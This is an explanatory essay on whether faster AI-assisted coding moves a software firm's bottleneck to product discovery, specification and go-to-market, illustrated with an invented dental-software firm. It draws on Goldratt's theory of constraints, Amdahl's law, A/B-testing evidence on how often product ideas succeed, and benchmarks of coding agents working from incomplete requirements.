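# Why faster AI-assisted coding shifts the bottleneck in software firms from engineering to product discovery and go-to-market

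## How a software firm turns an idea into revenue, and what a bottleneck is

AI coding tools write software from instructions in ordinary language. Early ones completed a line or two while a programmer typed. Newer coding agents plan a change, write it, run it and revise it over many steps, with occasional human checks. Writing code has become much quicker, and many people in the software industry conclude that engineers no longer set the pace of a software firm. The AI researcher Andrew Ng and others argue that the slow part is now product discovery, which means finding out which problems customers have and what would be worth building. Some add go-to-market, the work of bringing a product to customers, from positioning and pricing to selling it and getting people to use it. Others think engineering still causes most of the delay. The blogger Philipp Dubach, in *93% of Developers Use AI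 Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved*, blames requirements, review and testing.

These claims are all about a sequence of stages and which one has the least spare capacity, so the stages need describing first.

### The stages and who does them

Take an invented firm that sells appointment software to dental clinics, and follow one feature through it.

It starts with discovery. Clinics complain that patients miss appointments. A product manager, who decides what a product team builds and in what order, talks to receptionists, looks at the records of missed appointments, and comes to think that text-message reminders would be worth more than the new calendar view the loudest customer keeps requesting. A designer and a senior engineer usually take part, and larger firms employ researchers to do the interviews. Much of discovery is dropping ideas, sometimes after showing five clinics a rough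 sketch.

Next the team writes a specification, a statement of what the software must do that is precise enough to build from and check against. It covers details such as how long before the appointment the reminder goes out, and what happens if the patient replies "cancel" or has two appointments on the same day. The product manager usually drafts it, and designers and engineers fill in the cases nobody had thought of. Coding can go ahead without these details, but then the programmer or the agent decides them.

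Engineers now write code largely by directing AI agents. They submit their work as a pull request, a proposed change to the firm's codebase. Automated tests check the change, and another engineer must review it before it is added. In a firm that handles patient records, a security specialist may also review it. The change then reaches users in a release, a packaged version of the software. A firm with a web product may release several times a day, while a medical device maker may release only a few times a year.

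At this point the feature exists but has earned nothing. A product marketer works out the messaging, the agreed account of what the feature does, whom it is for, and why it is worth buying. Someone sets a price. For the launch, the marketer announces the feature and prepares sales enablement, the training and material that help salespeople explain and sell it. Salespeople then pitch it to clinics, often with a technical colleague who gives the demonstration. A large chain of clinics may spend months on legal and security checks before it signs. Many firms skip most of these steps and let customers sign up with a credit card.

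The last step is adoption. A clinic that pays for reminders and never switches them on will probably not renew, and a firm that charges by subscription depends on renewals. Customer success managers are responsible for adoption. For complicated products, firms also send forward-deployed engineers, who work with customers to adapt and install the software.

Real firms are less orderly. In a three-person start-up, the founder may hold four of these jobs. Stages also overlap, and what customers tell the customer success manager often becomes the product manager's project a month later. Still, the sequence is accurate enough to reason with, and nearly everyone in the debate uses some version of it.

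### Throughput and the theory of constraints

A bottleneck, or constraint, is the stage of a process with the least capacity. It sets the throughput of the whole process, which is the number of finished items delivered in a given time. The management consultant Eliyahu Goldratt built the theory of constraints on these ideas and introduced it in 1984 in *The Goal*, a novel he wrote with Jeff Cox about the manager of a struggling factory. The theory's central claim is that throughput rises only when more work flows through the constraint. Improving any other stage produces idle capacity or a pile of half-finished work.

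Suppose that each quarter the dental firm can do discovery for 12 features, code 8, review 15 and launch 10. Its output is the smallest of these numbers, 8 features a quarter, so coding is the bottleneck.

Now coding agents triple coding capacity, from 8 to 24. Output rises only to 10, because launch can handle no more than that and is now the bottleneck. The 200% increase in coding capacity has raised output by 25%, and the firm would have got the same gain by raising coding capacity from 8 to 10. A manager who had read that discovery is the new bottleneck might hire another product manager, but this wouldn't raise output, because discovery can already handle 12.

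Discovery still hands over 12 features a quarter and the engineers can now build all 12, but the marketers can launch only 10. Two finished features pile up each quarter. After a year there are eight, and a newly built feature waits most of a quarter to launch. Before the agents arrived, ideas piled up in front of coding, but ideas cost less to leave waiting than tested code does. Goldratt advises getting the most out of the constraint and holding the other stages to its pace, then adding capacity there, and looking for the next constraint once that one no longer limits output.

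Small changes in the invented figures produce each of the rival positions in the debate. If the firm could launch 13 features instead of 10, discovery would be the bottleneck after the tripling, at 12 features. If it could review only 9, the bottleneck would have stayed in engineering. The bottleneck moves to the stage with the next lowest capacity, but identifying that stage in an actual firm requires measurement. The usual signs are a queue in front of a stage and idle people after it, and the decisive test is to add capacity at the suspected stage and see whether total output rises.

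In a software firm, a queue is an unreliable sign of a bottleneck, because weak product discovery may not create one. A product manager can always hand engineers twelve ideas a quarter. If nine of them are poor, the shortage of good ideas shows up much later, when customers ignore the resulting features. The model doesn't capture this because it counts features as if they were all worth the same.

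Goldratt deals with part of this difficulty by defining throughput as the money a business makes through sales, so anything made but not yet sold is inventory. By that measure, the dental firm's eight unlaunched features are a cost. In his theory, the constraint can also lie outside the firm, when a business can produce more than its market will buy. Adding capacity in engineering or product management doesn't help then, and the firm has to find or create demand.

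### Lead time and Amdahl's law

Throughput is how much comes out. Lead time is how long one item takes to get from idea to customer, and it follows a different rule. Suppose, again with made-up figures, that text-message reminders take the dental firm 16 weeks in all.

| Stage | Weeks at present | Coding five times faster | Instant coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Specification | 1 | 1 | 1 |
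| Coding | 6 | 1.2 | 0 |
| Review | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Launch | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 16 | 11.2 | 10 |

Coding is the longest stage, but making it five times faster still leaves 70% of the original wait. Even if coding took no time, the clinics would wait 10 weeks for their reminders.

Computer scientists know this pattern as Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who presented the argument in 1967 about computers with many processors. Extra processors speed up only the part of a program that can use them, and the rest of the program takes as long as it did before. If a share *p* of the total time becomes *s* times faster, then

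overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

For the dental firm, *p* is 6/16, or 0.375. With *s* at 5, the formula gives a speed-up of about 1.43, which is 16 weeks divided by 11.2. As *s* grows, the speed-up approaches but never reaches 1/0.625, or 1.6. Even with instant coding, the firm would have to cut two more weeks from the rest of the process to halve its lead time to 8 weeks.

A week saved at any stage shortens lead time by a week, so lead time has no bottleneck in Goldratt's sense, only a longest stage. For the dental firm with faster coding, that stage is discovery, which takes 4 of the 11.2 weeks, even though launch limits the number of features the firm ships per quarter. Two managers at the firm could therefore name different bottlenecks and both be right, if one is thinking about how long customers wait and the other about how much the firm ships. People who argue publicly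 about the new bottleneck seldom specify whether they mean lead time or output.

Both calculations assume that the other stages stay the same, which may be too strict. An engineer with time to spare can review more pull requests, and a product manager who can get a working prototype the same day may need fewer weeks of discovery. But review could also slow down if agents produce more code than reviewers can comfortably read.

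### Brooks and the older form of the argument

The idea that writing code was never the hard part is much older than AI coding tools. Its classic statement is "No Silver Bullet", a 1986 essay by Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system in the 1960s. Brooks divided the difficulties of software into accidental and essential ones. Accidental difficulties come from the tools of the day, such as clumsy programming languages or slow machines. Essential difficulties are part of the problem itself, which is to work out what the software should do and design a large set of consistent concepts. Brooks thought better tools had already removed much of the accidental difficulty, and he predicted that no single development would improve productivity tenfold within the next ten years.

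His reasoning applies the logic of Amdahl's law to effort. Unless accidental difficulties take up more than nine-tenths of the effort, removing all of them cannot raise productivity tenfold.

*Human-AI Collaboration and the Transformation of Software Engineering Work* (Alenezi, 2026) applies the argument to coding agents. Alenezi argues that as code becomes easier to produce, the constraint on software quality moves from producing code to stating intent, controlling the architecture and verifying the result. The paper interprets other people's studies and does not measure how far the constraint has moved, and it addresses quality rather than revenue. It also draws on the computer scientist Peter Naur, who saw the builders' understanding of a software project, more than the program text, as its lasting asset. If Naur is right, a firm whose agents write most of the code could own a lot of software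 that none of its staff understand well.

Brooks only partly supports the claim that product work is the new bottleneck, though people who make it like to cite him. He considered deciding what to build the hardest single part of building software. But he also counted designing the software and testing that design as essential, and engineers do most of that work. His essay is about as consistent with a bottleneck in engineering as with one in product management.

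Brooks's division between essential and accidental work may also no longer hold, because he was writing about tools that help people express a design they have already worked out. An agent told only that patients should get reminders will decide for itself what happens when a patient replies "cancel", and so does some of the essential work, perhaps badly.

### How capable coding agents are now

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tracks agents by their time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would need, that an agent is likely to complete at a given success rate, usually 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) put the time horizon of the best model of March 2025 at about 50 minutes and found that the figure had been doubling roughly every seven months.

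A later account, Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), gives a shorter doubling time for METR's plot, about four months. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated the measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, adding tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones. They found some capabilities still improving exponentially. Coding has gained a great deal from reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its successes, because a computer can check whether a program works.

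A decision about what to build has no such check. METR also tested models on tasks that call for judgment, and they did worse. METR's staff found none of the AI evaluations that the models designed useful, according to Newsroom America. Even for technical work, the test figures may overstate what agents can do. The commentator Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates extrapolated from METR's measure with data that OpenAI and Google had released on their own internal use of AI. For the length of task that agents complete at an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Those internal tasks were largely research, so the gap could be different, perhaps smaller, for ordinary commercial features.

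The speedup an agent brings to a particular firm's coding stage therefore remains uncertain. LeadDev, a trade publication for engineering managers, reports that gains on single tasks shrink by the time the software is released. For the dental firm, this uncertainty matters most if the speedup is small. The firm saves one week out of 16 if agents make coding 1.2 times faster, and nearly five weeks if they make it five times faster. Any further speedup can save at most another 1.2 weeks.

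## The view that deciding what to build is now the bottleneck

Andrew Ng uses the term "product management bottleneck" for the difficulty of choosing what to build. In *How to Get Through the Product Management Bottleneck*, he compares coding agents to the typewriter, which made writing easier and left writers stuck on what to write. He says software teams now have "builder's block", and he thinks this applies most to early-stage projects.

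### Ng's argument

Much of the argument depends on how long a team waits for users to react to a prototype. ArnoldIT's *Can Human Managers Keep Up with AI-Assisted Coders?* (2025) quotes podcast remarks in which Ng recalls that a prototype might once have taken three weeks to build, so waiting another week for feedback was no great loss. If the prototype takes a day, the same week's wait is "really painful".

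Amdahl's law also applies here. Coding now takes one day instead of 21, but waiting for feedback still takes seven, so the whole loop has gone from 28 days to 8 and is only 3.5 times faster. Waiting has grown from a quarter of the loop to seven-eighths. Making coding instant would save one more day, while getting feedback in a day would save six.

This argument is about lead time. Waiting for reactions to a prototype limits how soon the team can improve it, but engineers can build other prototypes in the meantime, so the wait need not limit how many the team makes.

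How far the argument applies beyond prototypes depends on how much faster other coding has become. In slides for a Stanford course, Ng put the speedup at ten times for prototypes and perhaps 50% for production software. At 50%, the dental firm's six weeks of coding would shrink to four, as long as its discovery takes. In *The Future of AI Agents with Andrew Ng* (June 2026), Ng described much larger speedups, with software taking a tenth or a hundredth of the time to write. Ng said the product management bottleneck had become "much worse in a good way" and that marketing, legal review and design had become bottlenecks too. They can't all be the constraint at once in Goldratt's sense, and Ng offers no measurements to rank them.

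In *AI Product Managers Will Be In-Demand*, Ng also argues that cheaper coding should raise demand for people who can decide what to build, because the two are complements, like cars and gasoline. When cars became cheaper, people bought more of them and therefore more gasoline. Ng expects firms to employ more product managers per engineer.

In the standard economic model with two inputs, this follows only if demand for software responds strongly enough to its price. The elasticity of demand must exceed the elasticity of substitution between coding and deciding, which measures how easily one can replace the other. Cars and gasoline are very poor substitutes, since a second car doesn't help a driver with no fuel. It is less clear how well coding can substitute for deciding, because a firm that can build cheaply may skip an argument about three designs by building all three and keeping the one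 that customers use.

*The Bottleneck Moved*, a product manager's account, describes the bottleneck from inside a firm. The manager wrote a precise specification for a small interface change, twelve text replacements across seven files. An engineer had it running in a pre-production system in under two hours, less time than the specification had taken to write. Roughly 68 feature requests were waiting, but the manager had no other specification of the same quality ready and concluded, "I was the constraint." If product work is the bottleneck, engineers should have time to spare while product managers are overloaded, as happened here. But replacing labels is about as easy as an agent's work gets, and a larger feature would have kept the engineer busy for longer.

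### Which work agents will take over last

The developer Laurie Voss (2026) reaches a similar view in *We are all Product Engineers now* through a ten-year forecast. Voss breaks the cost of making software into parts and sorts them by how soon he expects agents to take them over.

| Voss's category | Work |
|---|---|
| Collapsed | Writing code |
| Going soon | Reviewing code; maintaining it |
| Next on the chopping block | Shipping code to production; scaling up |
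| Possibly safe | Deciding what to build; deciding what counts as good; making the product delightful |

Voss considers deciding what to build "the most durable part of the job". Voss bases this forecast on the explicit assumptions that agents will learn to do everything that comes after coding, from review to scaling, and that demand for software has no practical upper limit.

Voss's list supports Ng less than it appears to. Voss thinks agents are still mediocre at review, testing and deployment, which would leave plenty of today's delay inside engineering. Work that is hard to automate also may not cause delays, if the people who do it have time to spare. The list omits marketing, user acquisition and retention, so it can't be used to compare product work with selling. Voss's main reason for calling product decisions durable is not having seen anyone set an agent to work on them, but some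 firms have since begun to try simulated users and AI interviewers.

*The Bottleneck Moved* borrows its vocabulary from *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, by the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2026). They describe software development as a "decide-execute-deliver sandwich". Deciding covers framing the problem, specifying and planning. Executing covers design and implementation. Delivering covers testing, verification, integration and maintenance, so it has little to do with selling. A team may switch between these kinds of work many times a day.

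Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI has compressed the middle layer and that better models won't compress the other two. Deciding what to build requires thinking about users' needs, market signals, the organization's priorities and sometimes regulation. They expect people to hand more decisions to AI but don't expect the deciding layer to shrink. Once any firm can delegate a decision, making it well no longer gives an advantage, and competition moves to harder decisions that people still have to make.

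That is a good reason to expect human judgment to stay valuable, but a weaker reason to expect deciding to stay slow, because a firm that hands over its routine decisions gets that time back, however it then uses it. Narayanan and Kapoor also consider verification as much of a bottleneck as deciding, so they agree with Ng only in part.

### How often product ideas succeed

Discovery is also hard to speed up because most ideas that look good to the people who build them turn out not to help, and firms need time and customers to find out which ones do.

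The best evidence comes from A/B tests. A firm randomly assigns users to see either the existing product or a changed version, then compares the two groups on a measure such as the share who buy. Because the assignment is random, a difference too large to be luck must come from the change.

Kohavi, Crook and colleagues (2009), in *Online Experimentation at Microsoft*, reported that only about a third of the ideas Microsoft tested improved the measure they were meant to improve. Another third made no significant difference, and the remaining third did harm. Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022), in *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*, gathered success rates from several sources and calculated how many apparent successes would come from changes that did nothing and tested well by luck.

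| Source of the estimate | Ideas that succeed | False successes, adequate tests | False successes, undersized tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 33% | 5.9% | 20.0% |
| Avinash Kaushik, author on web analytics | 20% | 11.1% | 33.3% |
| Bing | 15% | 15.0% | 41.5% |
| Booking.com, Google Ads, Netflix | 10% | 22.0% | 52.9% |
| Airbnb search | 8% | 26.4% | 59.0% |

If a firm tests 100 ideas at the 10% rate, ten are good. An adequate test, with an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement, finds eight of them. Each of the 90 useless ideas has a 2.5% chance of passing by luck, so about two pass, and roughly a fifth of the apparent successes are false. If the firm hurries and runs tests so small that they detect only 20% of real improvements, it finds only two good ideas, while about two useless ones still pass.

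The success rates are rough. Companies calculate them differently, and Kohavi and co-authors call the figures ballpark estimates. Kaushik's figure is closer to a rule of thumb than a measurement. Microsoft's teams tended to test ideas they were unsure of, which would lower the rate, although Amazon commonly tested every new feature and also stayed below 50%. Raw ideas presumably do worse than these rates suggest, because the tested ideas had all survived internal review and been built. Most of the tests concern changes to big, heavily used websites. A young product with obvious gaps may well have a higher success rate than a search engine that thousands of people have already tuned.

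Even with this uncertainty, the rates explain how a firm could ship far more and gain very little. Suppose the dental firm had no trouble launching features and released everything it built, and that a third helped, a third did nothing and a third did harm. If the gains and losses were of similar size, they would cancel out whether the firm released 8 features a quarter or 24. In an example from Kohavi and colleagues, a team that launches ten ideas without measuring them gains little, but one that measures them, keeps the three or four good ones and drops the rest does well.

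### How many users a test needs

For a test with two equal groups, Kohavi and colleagues give the number of users needed in each group as

*n* ≈ 16*σ*² / *δ*²,

where *σ*² is the variance of the measure and *δ* is the smallest effect the firm wants to detect.

The 16 follows from two conventions. Analysts count a difference as significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. They also want an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of size *δ*, which requires *δ* to be another 0.84 standard errors above that threshold, or 2.8 in total. The standard error of the difference between two groups of *n* users is *σ*√(2/*n*). Solving for *n* gives 2 × 2.8² × *σ*²/*δ*², or 15.68*σ*²/*δ*², which analysts round up to 16*σ*²/*δ*².

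For a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a visitor buys, *σ*² equals *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share who say yes. Take an online shop where 5% of visitors buy, and a change that would raise this by a quarter of a percentage point, to 5.25%. Then

*n* ≈ 16 × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.0025² = 121,600

users in each group, or 243,200 for the test. With a million visitors a month, the shop can run about four such tests a month if no visitor takes part in more than one. An agent that writes forty variants in an afternoon doesn't change that number.

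The example also assumes an unusually large effect. In *Power Analysis is Essential*, Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues (2026) call an improvement of this size a large win and say that typical effects are below 1% of the starting figure. A 1% effect would raise the shop's rate from 5% to 5.05%. Because the required sample size rises with the square of the precision, detecting that effect would take about three million users in each group, or six months of the shop's traffic.

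They also ran three tests of rounded against square buttons, a change that an agent could code in minutes. SeaWorld Orlando's website ran the test for six weeks, with about 2.9 million users. Two Norwegian retail sites ran it for 16 weeks, with about two million users each, although their calculations had called for only around two months. None of the three tests showed a statistically significant effect.

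Firms with a lot of traffic can run more tests by putting each user into many at once. Users are randomly assigned separately for each test, so the other changes reach both groups about equally and don't bias the comparison. *Online randomized controlled experiments at scale* (Kohavi, Tang and colleagues, 2020) describes how Google, LinkedIn and Microsoft all moved to this system, and how a single user might be in tens of experiments. The method goes wrong if changes interact. For example, two changes might each add a line above the buy button and together push it off the screen. The platforms can keep users from getting changes that are known to conflict, and these firms found unexpected conflicts rare.

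If the shop put every visitor into ten tests at once, it could run about 40 tests a month. Each test would still need 243,200 visitors, or about a week's traffic, so overlapping the tests would produce more results but wouldn't produce any single result sooner. Some results take longer regardless of sample size, because customers need time to show whether they will stay.

Many firms have too few users to run such tests. Kohavi and colleagues advise having at least thousands of active users, preferably tens of thousands. Say the dental firm has 800 clinics, and 90% of them renew each year. By the same formula, a test with 400 clinics in each group could reliably detect only a rise of at least six percentage points in renewals, and the result would take a year to arrive. A firm like this has to learn mostly from conversations, complaints and a few customers willing to try things.

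### Deciding by informed intuition

Ng's remedy is to decide faster. He values product managers who know users well enough to decide by gut and often be right. His own teams were "increasingly relying on gut", according to Briefly's *Andrew Ng says the real bottleneck in AI startups isn't coding*. That gut feeling has to come from a mental model of the user, which the manager builds from interviews, surveys, market reports and observed behavior and can then use to make decisions without ordering a new study each time.

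A related proposal is to remove the hand-over between product managers and engineers. In *AI-Native Software Development Needs Generalists*, Ng observes that even a team of one product manager and one engineer loses time to communication, and that the fastest teams have engineers who can make product decisions themselves.

Ng's main example is awkward for the remedy. Ng's team was debating which of four features users would prefer, so it surveyed about 1,000 users, and the results contradicted Ng's guess. Ng argues against simply building the survey's favorite, because surveys can be flawed and slow. Ng prefers to work out why the guess was wrong, correct the mental model behind it and decide from that, because the correction will also help with later decisions.

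That last point is sensible, but Ng discovered the mistake only because the team had stopped to run a survey. If it had decided by gut that week, it would have built the wrong feature, according to the survey. With 1,000 answers, the margin of error is about three percentage points, so chance probably doesn't explain the result unless the features were nearly tied. But people may have misjudged what they would use. Ng doesn't say which feature the team built or how well it did, so we can't tell from the story whether the corrected intuition was any better than the survey.

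Other evidence suggests that people are poor at predicting which product changes will work. Kohavi and colleagues offered Microsoft staff and others a polo shirt for correctly guessing the outcomes of six out of eight past A/B tests. More than 200 people tried and nobody won. They averaged 2.3 correct answers, below the 2.7 expected from random guessing with three options per test. In another contest, 3 of 21 people picked the best of six designs for a property-search box, about what chance would produce.

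Neither contest tested the kind of product manager Ng has in mind. Many of the guessers may not have known the users, and people who want to show that prediction is hard are likely to pick tests with surprising results. But Kohavi and co-authors also quote Regis Hadiaris of Quicken Loans, who had run tests for five years and still guessed the outcome correctly only about a third of the time.

Intuition also needs feedback to improve, and an unmeasured launch provides little. Microsoft's Office Online once replaced a yes-or-no rating with five stars and lost over 80% of its responses. Microsoft took eight months to detect the problem, analyze it and replace the new version. If a drop that large can take so long to find and fix, a product manager won't learn much from a drop of 3%.

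Numbers are also incomplete, which is the best argument for Ng's kind of empathy. Breunig (2025), in *Bottleneck or Bisect*, cites the launch of OpenAI's GPT-5, when many users were upset at losing GPT-4o, an older model they had become attached to. Breunig doubts that any analysis of what people used ChatGPT for would have revealed that some of them thought of it as a friend.

Ng accepts that intuition doesn't work for systems that make huge numbers of decisions, such as which advertisement to show on each page. For a handful of decisions that a team can easily reverse, deciding fast seems reasonable even if the guess is often wrong. But the evidence that experienced product managers guess well is weak, and if a firm replaces slow decisions with fast bad ones, deciding what to build is still its bottleneck, though the problem is harder to see.

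### Whether product was always the bottleneck

Some people who agree that product work is important dispute that the bottleneck has shifted. Narayanan and Kapoor write that coding "isn't, and never was, the bottleneck". They cite a 2019 review in which developers spent between 9% and 61% of their time coding, depending on the study. Brodzinski says in *Development Speed Is Not a Bottleneck* that the pace of development was never a key constraint on a product's success.

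The share of time developers spend coding doesn't show whether coding is the bottleneck, because a developer who codes for only a third of the day may still be the scarcest person in the firm. If coding had never been a constraint anywhere, making it faster should have added nothing to output. Yet Narayanan and Kapoor themselves cite a study of 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub in which agents led to eight times as many lines of code and 30% more releases. Releases grew far less than code did, but the increase suggests that slow coding had been holding back some of those projects, unless the agents also sped up testing and release.

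On the other side, Rich Mironov, a product management consultant, writes in *AI Bottlenecks* that he spent 40 years seeing the design, writing and testing of software as the bottleneck. Kohavi and colleagues similarly found in 2020 that, at firms where testing an idea had become almost free, innovation was limited by the ability to come up with ideas and code them.

The two camps mostly define output differently. Coding was often the limit if output means features shipped, but if it means products that people want, choosing what to build may always have mattered more, since most of the ideas in Kohavi's tests failed when people still wrote all the code by hand. Under the second definition, agents have changed less than Ng suggests, and putting more effort into product decisions would have been good advice in 2009.

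*How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), an interview study of 20 people who build agents for software engineering, supports a mixed answer. Sixteen of them said they now implemented things faster. As coding took up less of their attention, some existing work became more visible, and some new work appeared. Evaluation, for example, used to be a final check, but it now guides each round of development because agents are opaque and unpredictable. The interviewees mostly build agents with the help of agents, so this shift may have gone further for them than for an ordinary software team.

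### Prototypes as a way of discovering

Building is one way a team decides what to build, although Ng's argument treats the two as separate stages. Ng's Stanford slides recommend making 20 prototypes to see what works. If each had an independent 10% chance of being good, the chance of getting at least one good prototype would be 88% with 20 and 27% with three. Breunig reports that product managers and engineers who have taken up AI now often build a quick demo instead of writing several pages of specification, and that people give better feedback when they have something to react to.

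Faster coding also lets a team try ideas that nobody would have fought for. Bing gave low priority to a simple change to its advertisement titles that took days to code, but the change was worth more than $100 million a year. Kohavi and colleagues saw no strong correlation between the effort needed to code an idea and the idea's value.

Not every idea needs a test on a quarter of a million people. *Navigating the Evaluation Funnel to Optimize Iteration Speed for Recommender Systems* (2024) points out that it is often much easier to show that an idea fails than that it works. A team can throw out most of its ideas after rough, early checks and save the expensive tests for the rest. Some of the waiting that Ng complains of also comes from how teams are organized. AI Engineer (2025) describes teams at the payments company Stripe that aimed to show users something, hear back and ship an improvement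 in less than a day.

So part of what looks like a product bottleneck should ease as coding gets faster. Getting more of customers' attention is harder. Showing each of 20 prototypes to five clinics takes 100 sessions with receptionists who have patients waiting, and someone still has to judge which reactions to believe.

Faster coding also removes a safeguard. *When Shipping Becomes Too Easy*, an essay on Mozilla.ai's company blog, argues that slow coding used to hold back weak ideas, and that the cost of building the wrong thing rises as the cost of building collapses. The second claim is doubtful if taken literally, because a wrong feature is now cheaper to build. The remaining problems come after release, when support staff have to learn the feature, users have to find their way around it, and the product becomes a little less coherent. A prototype that five clinics try and the firm then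 deletes causes almost none of these problems, which begin when a prototype works well enough that someone decides to ship it.

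## The view that writing precise specifications is now the bottleneck

A firm can know what it wants and still describe it badly. The dental firm might be right that clinics need text-message reminders, yet give its agent a one-line ticket and leave it to guess the details. People who hold the specification view think firms now lose much of their time or quality at this step.

A human developer who gets a vague ticket will often ask what it means, whereas an agent is more likely to pick an interpretation and carry on. One practitioner interviewed by Claudino, Xing and colleagues (2026) for *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development* described the agent as "making a decision even if I don't".

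### What a usable specification contains

*The Work Moved Upstream*, an essay by someone who helps product teams use coding agents, describes a developer who asks an AI to "build a notification system". The code passes its tests, but once live it sends 50,000 emails in four minutes because nobody mentioned a limit on how fast it could send them. The essay names no firm, so the story is better as an illustration than as evidence.

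A specification that would have prevented the flood might look like this. The contents are invented, but the headings mostly follow a template that Onagh and Nayebi (2026) gave to programmers in *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code*.

| Part | Notification system |
|---|---|
| Behavior | Email customers when an order ships or when they ask to reset a password |
| Limits | Send at most 600 emails a minute |
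| Invariants (rules that always hold) | No customer gets the same notice twice |
| Forbidden behavior | Never send shipping notices to customers who have opted out of them |
| Edge cases | If more than 600 emails are waiting, hold the rest in a queue |
| Tie-breaking | Password resets go first |
| Acceptance test | Given 50,000 waiting emails, when the system runs for four minutes, then at most 2,400 go out and the rest stay queued |

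The missing rule takes only one line to write, but the hard part was realizing that it needed to be written down. A much longer document without it would not have helped. A trial release to a few hundred customers might also have exposed the fault, so the story is about as good an argument for careful testing as for careful specification.

In another case from the same essay, someone specified a size as "up to 14" when it had to be exactly 14. The agent built every size up to 14, and the tests passed because they checked the code against the specification as written. Only a person who knew the intention could have caught the error.

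Onagh and Nayebi tested how much this kind of detail matters. They had 72 people with training in requirements write a small Python program using ChatGPT-4o, a model from 2024, and ran 33 hidden tests on each result. Programs from people who prompted however they liked failed 21.5 tests on average. A short template covering the goal, inputs, outputs, acceptance criteria, constraints and assumptions barely reduced the average, to 19.7. The full template, which added invariants, forbidden behavior, edge cases and tie-breaking rules, reduced it to 11.4.

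The people without a template also overestimated their scores by about 23 percentage points, while those with the full template underestimated theirs by 22. The drop in failures was large, but in an adjusted model it lost statistical significance once the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. Even with the full template, only one program in 24 passed every test.

Evidence from real projects is weaker. Claudino and colleagues scored the specifications in 114 public code repositories. In the top-scoring third, 11.8% of commits (recorded code changes) fixed bugs, compared with 20.4% in the bottom third. But the top third also had about four times as many contributors, so those projects may just have been better run.

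### Specification-driven development

Some teams have built a whole working method around the specification. In specification-driven development, developers and agents agree on a written specification before the agent codes, and the agent works from that document instead of a chat. Farrag (2026), in *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox*, describes the steps in Spec Kit, a free toolkit from GitHub:

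1. The team writes a "constitution" of rules that apply to every feature, such as how to test and which architecture to use.
2. From a plain-language account of the goals and user journeys, the agent produces a specification.
3. The agent turns the specification into a technical plan, including the data model.
4. The agent splits the plan into small tasks that someone can test one at a time.
5. The agent writes the code.

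Another command checks that the documents agree with each other. The people review and correct along the way.

Teams differ in how long they treat the specification as authoritative. *The Impact of GenAI on the Future of Requirements Engineering* (2026) distinguishes three approaches. In spec-first development, the team uses the specification to guide the first build, and the code may later diverge from it. In spec-anchored development, the team maintains both and uses tests to keep them aligned. In spec-as-source development, people edit only the specification and regenerate the code from it.

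Spec-driven development has spread fast. In *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found specification files in more than 73,000 public GitHub repositories, nearly all of them added since the start of 2025.

### Farrag's thesis

Farrag argues that "specification discipline, not model capability, is the binding constraint" on how dependable AI-assisted software is. The paper bases this claim on two kinds of evidence and a theoretical argument.

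The larger body of evidence is a review of 67 sources, 29 of them peer-reviewed. Many report that individuals finish tasks faster with AI, while others report less stable releases and more rework. These findings establish that faster individual work doesn't always produce dependable software, but they don't show that poor specifications are the cause.

Farrag also reports a pilot in which 14 engineers on three projects worked as usual for two months, then with Spec Kit for two months. Median lead time per feature fell from 8–12 working days to 6–9, and rollbacks, where a team withdraws a release, fell from 2–4 a month to at most one. Writing the specification and plan took 45 to 90 minutes for a medium-sized feature. The pilot had no comparison group, and Farrag acknowledges that the AI models may have improved in the meantime.

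The rest is an argument from transaction cost economics, a theory of when people rely on detailed contracts. Farrag treats a request to an agent as a transaction and reasons that the contract should be tighter when the code is specific to one firm, the agent is unpredictable and requests are frequent. This is a sensible case for writing specifications, but Farrag leaves its predictions for others to test.

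Even if the thesis is right, it concerns dependability, not how many features a firm ships. Farrag, citing Goldratt, argues that code review is what limits output. Better specifications would only reduce that work, not remove it.

### What happens when instructions are incomplete

A direct test would vary the instructions and the model separately. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes close. It uses 100 tasks built from real jobs on the freelance site Upwork, each worth at least $4,000. An agent receives an incomplete request, can ask a simulated client unlimited questions, and then builds the software without further help. It passes only if the software passes every acceptance test. Li and colleagues also tested two of the nine models with no questions allowed and with the complete requirements supplied.

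| Model | No questions | After asking | Complete requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

When the models had to ask for missing requirements, the best of them, GPT-6 Astra, passed 67% of the tasks. Luna, a much weaker model, did better than that when it was given complete requirements, which is good support for Farrag's view. But model capability also matters. Pass rates after asking ranged from 39% to 67%, and Luna still failed a quarter of the tasks with every requirement.

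The scores agents got without asking questions probably exaggerate the problem. The tests require the program to start in a particular way and produce particular outputs, which an agent could hardly guess, and a real client might have accepted something else.

Agents do much worse when they have to notice missing information themselves. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) took 300 programming and database tasks and removed, contradicted or made vague three to five details in each. With all the details restored, models solved 75–89% of tasks within three attempts. When they had to decide whether to ask about the details, they solved 4–24%. On the programming tasks, no model asked about more than 36% of the gaps. Trinh and colleagues had picked tasks that were nearly impossible without the answers, which accounts for some of the drop, but the agents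 could have asked at any time.

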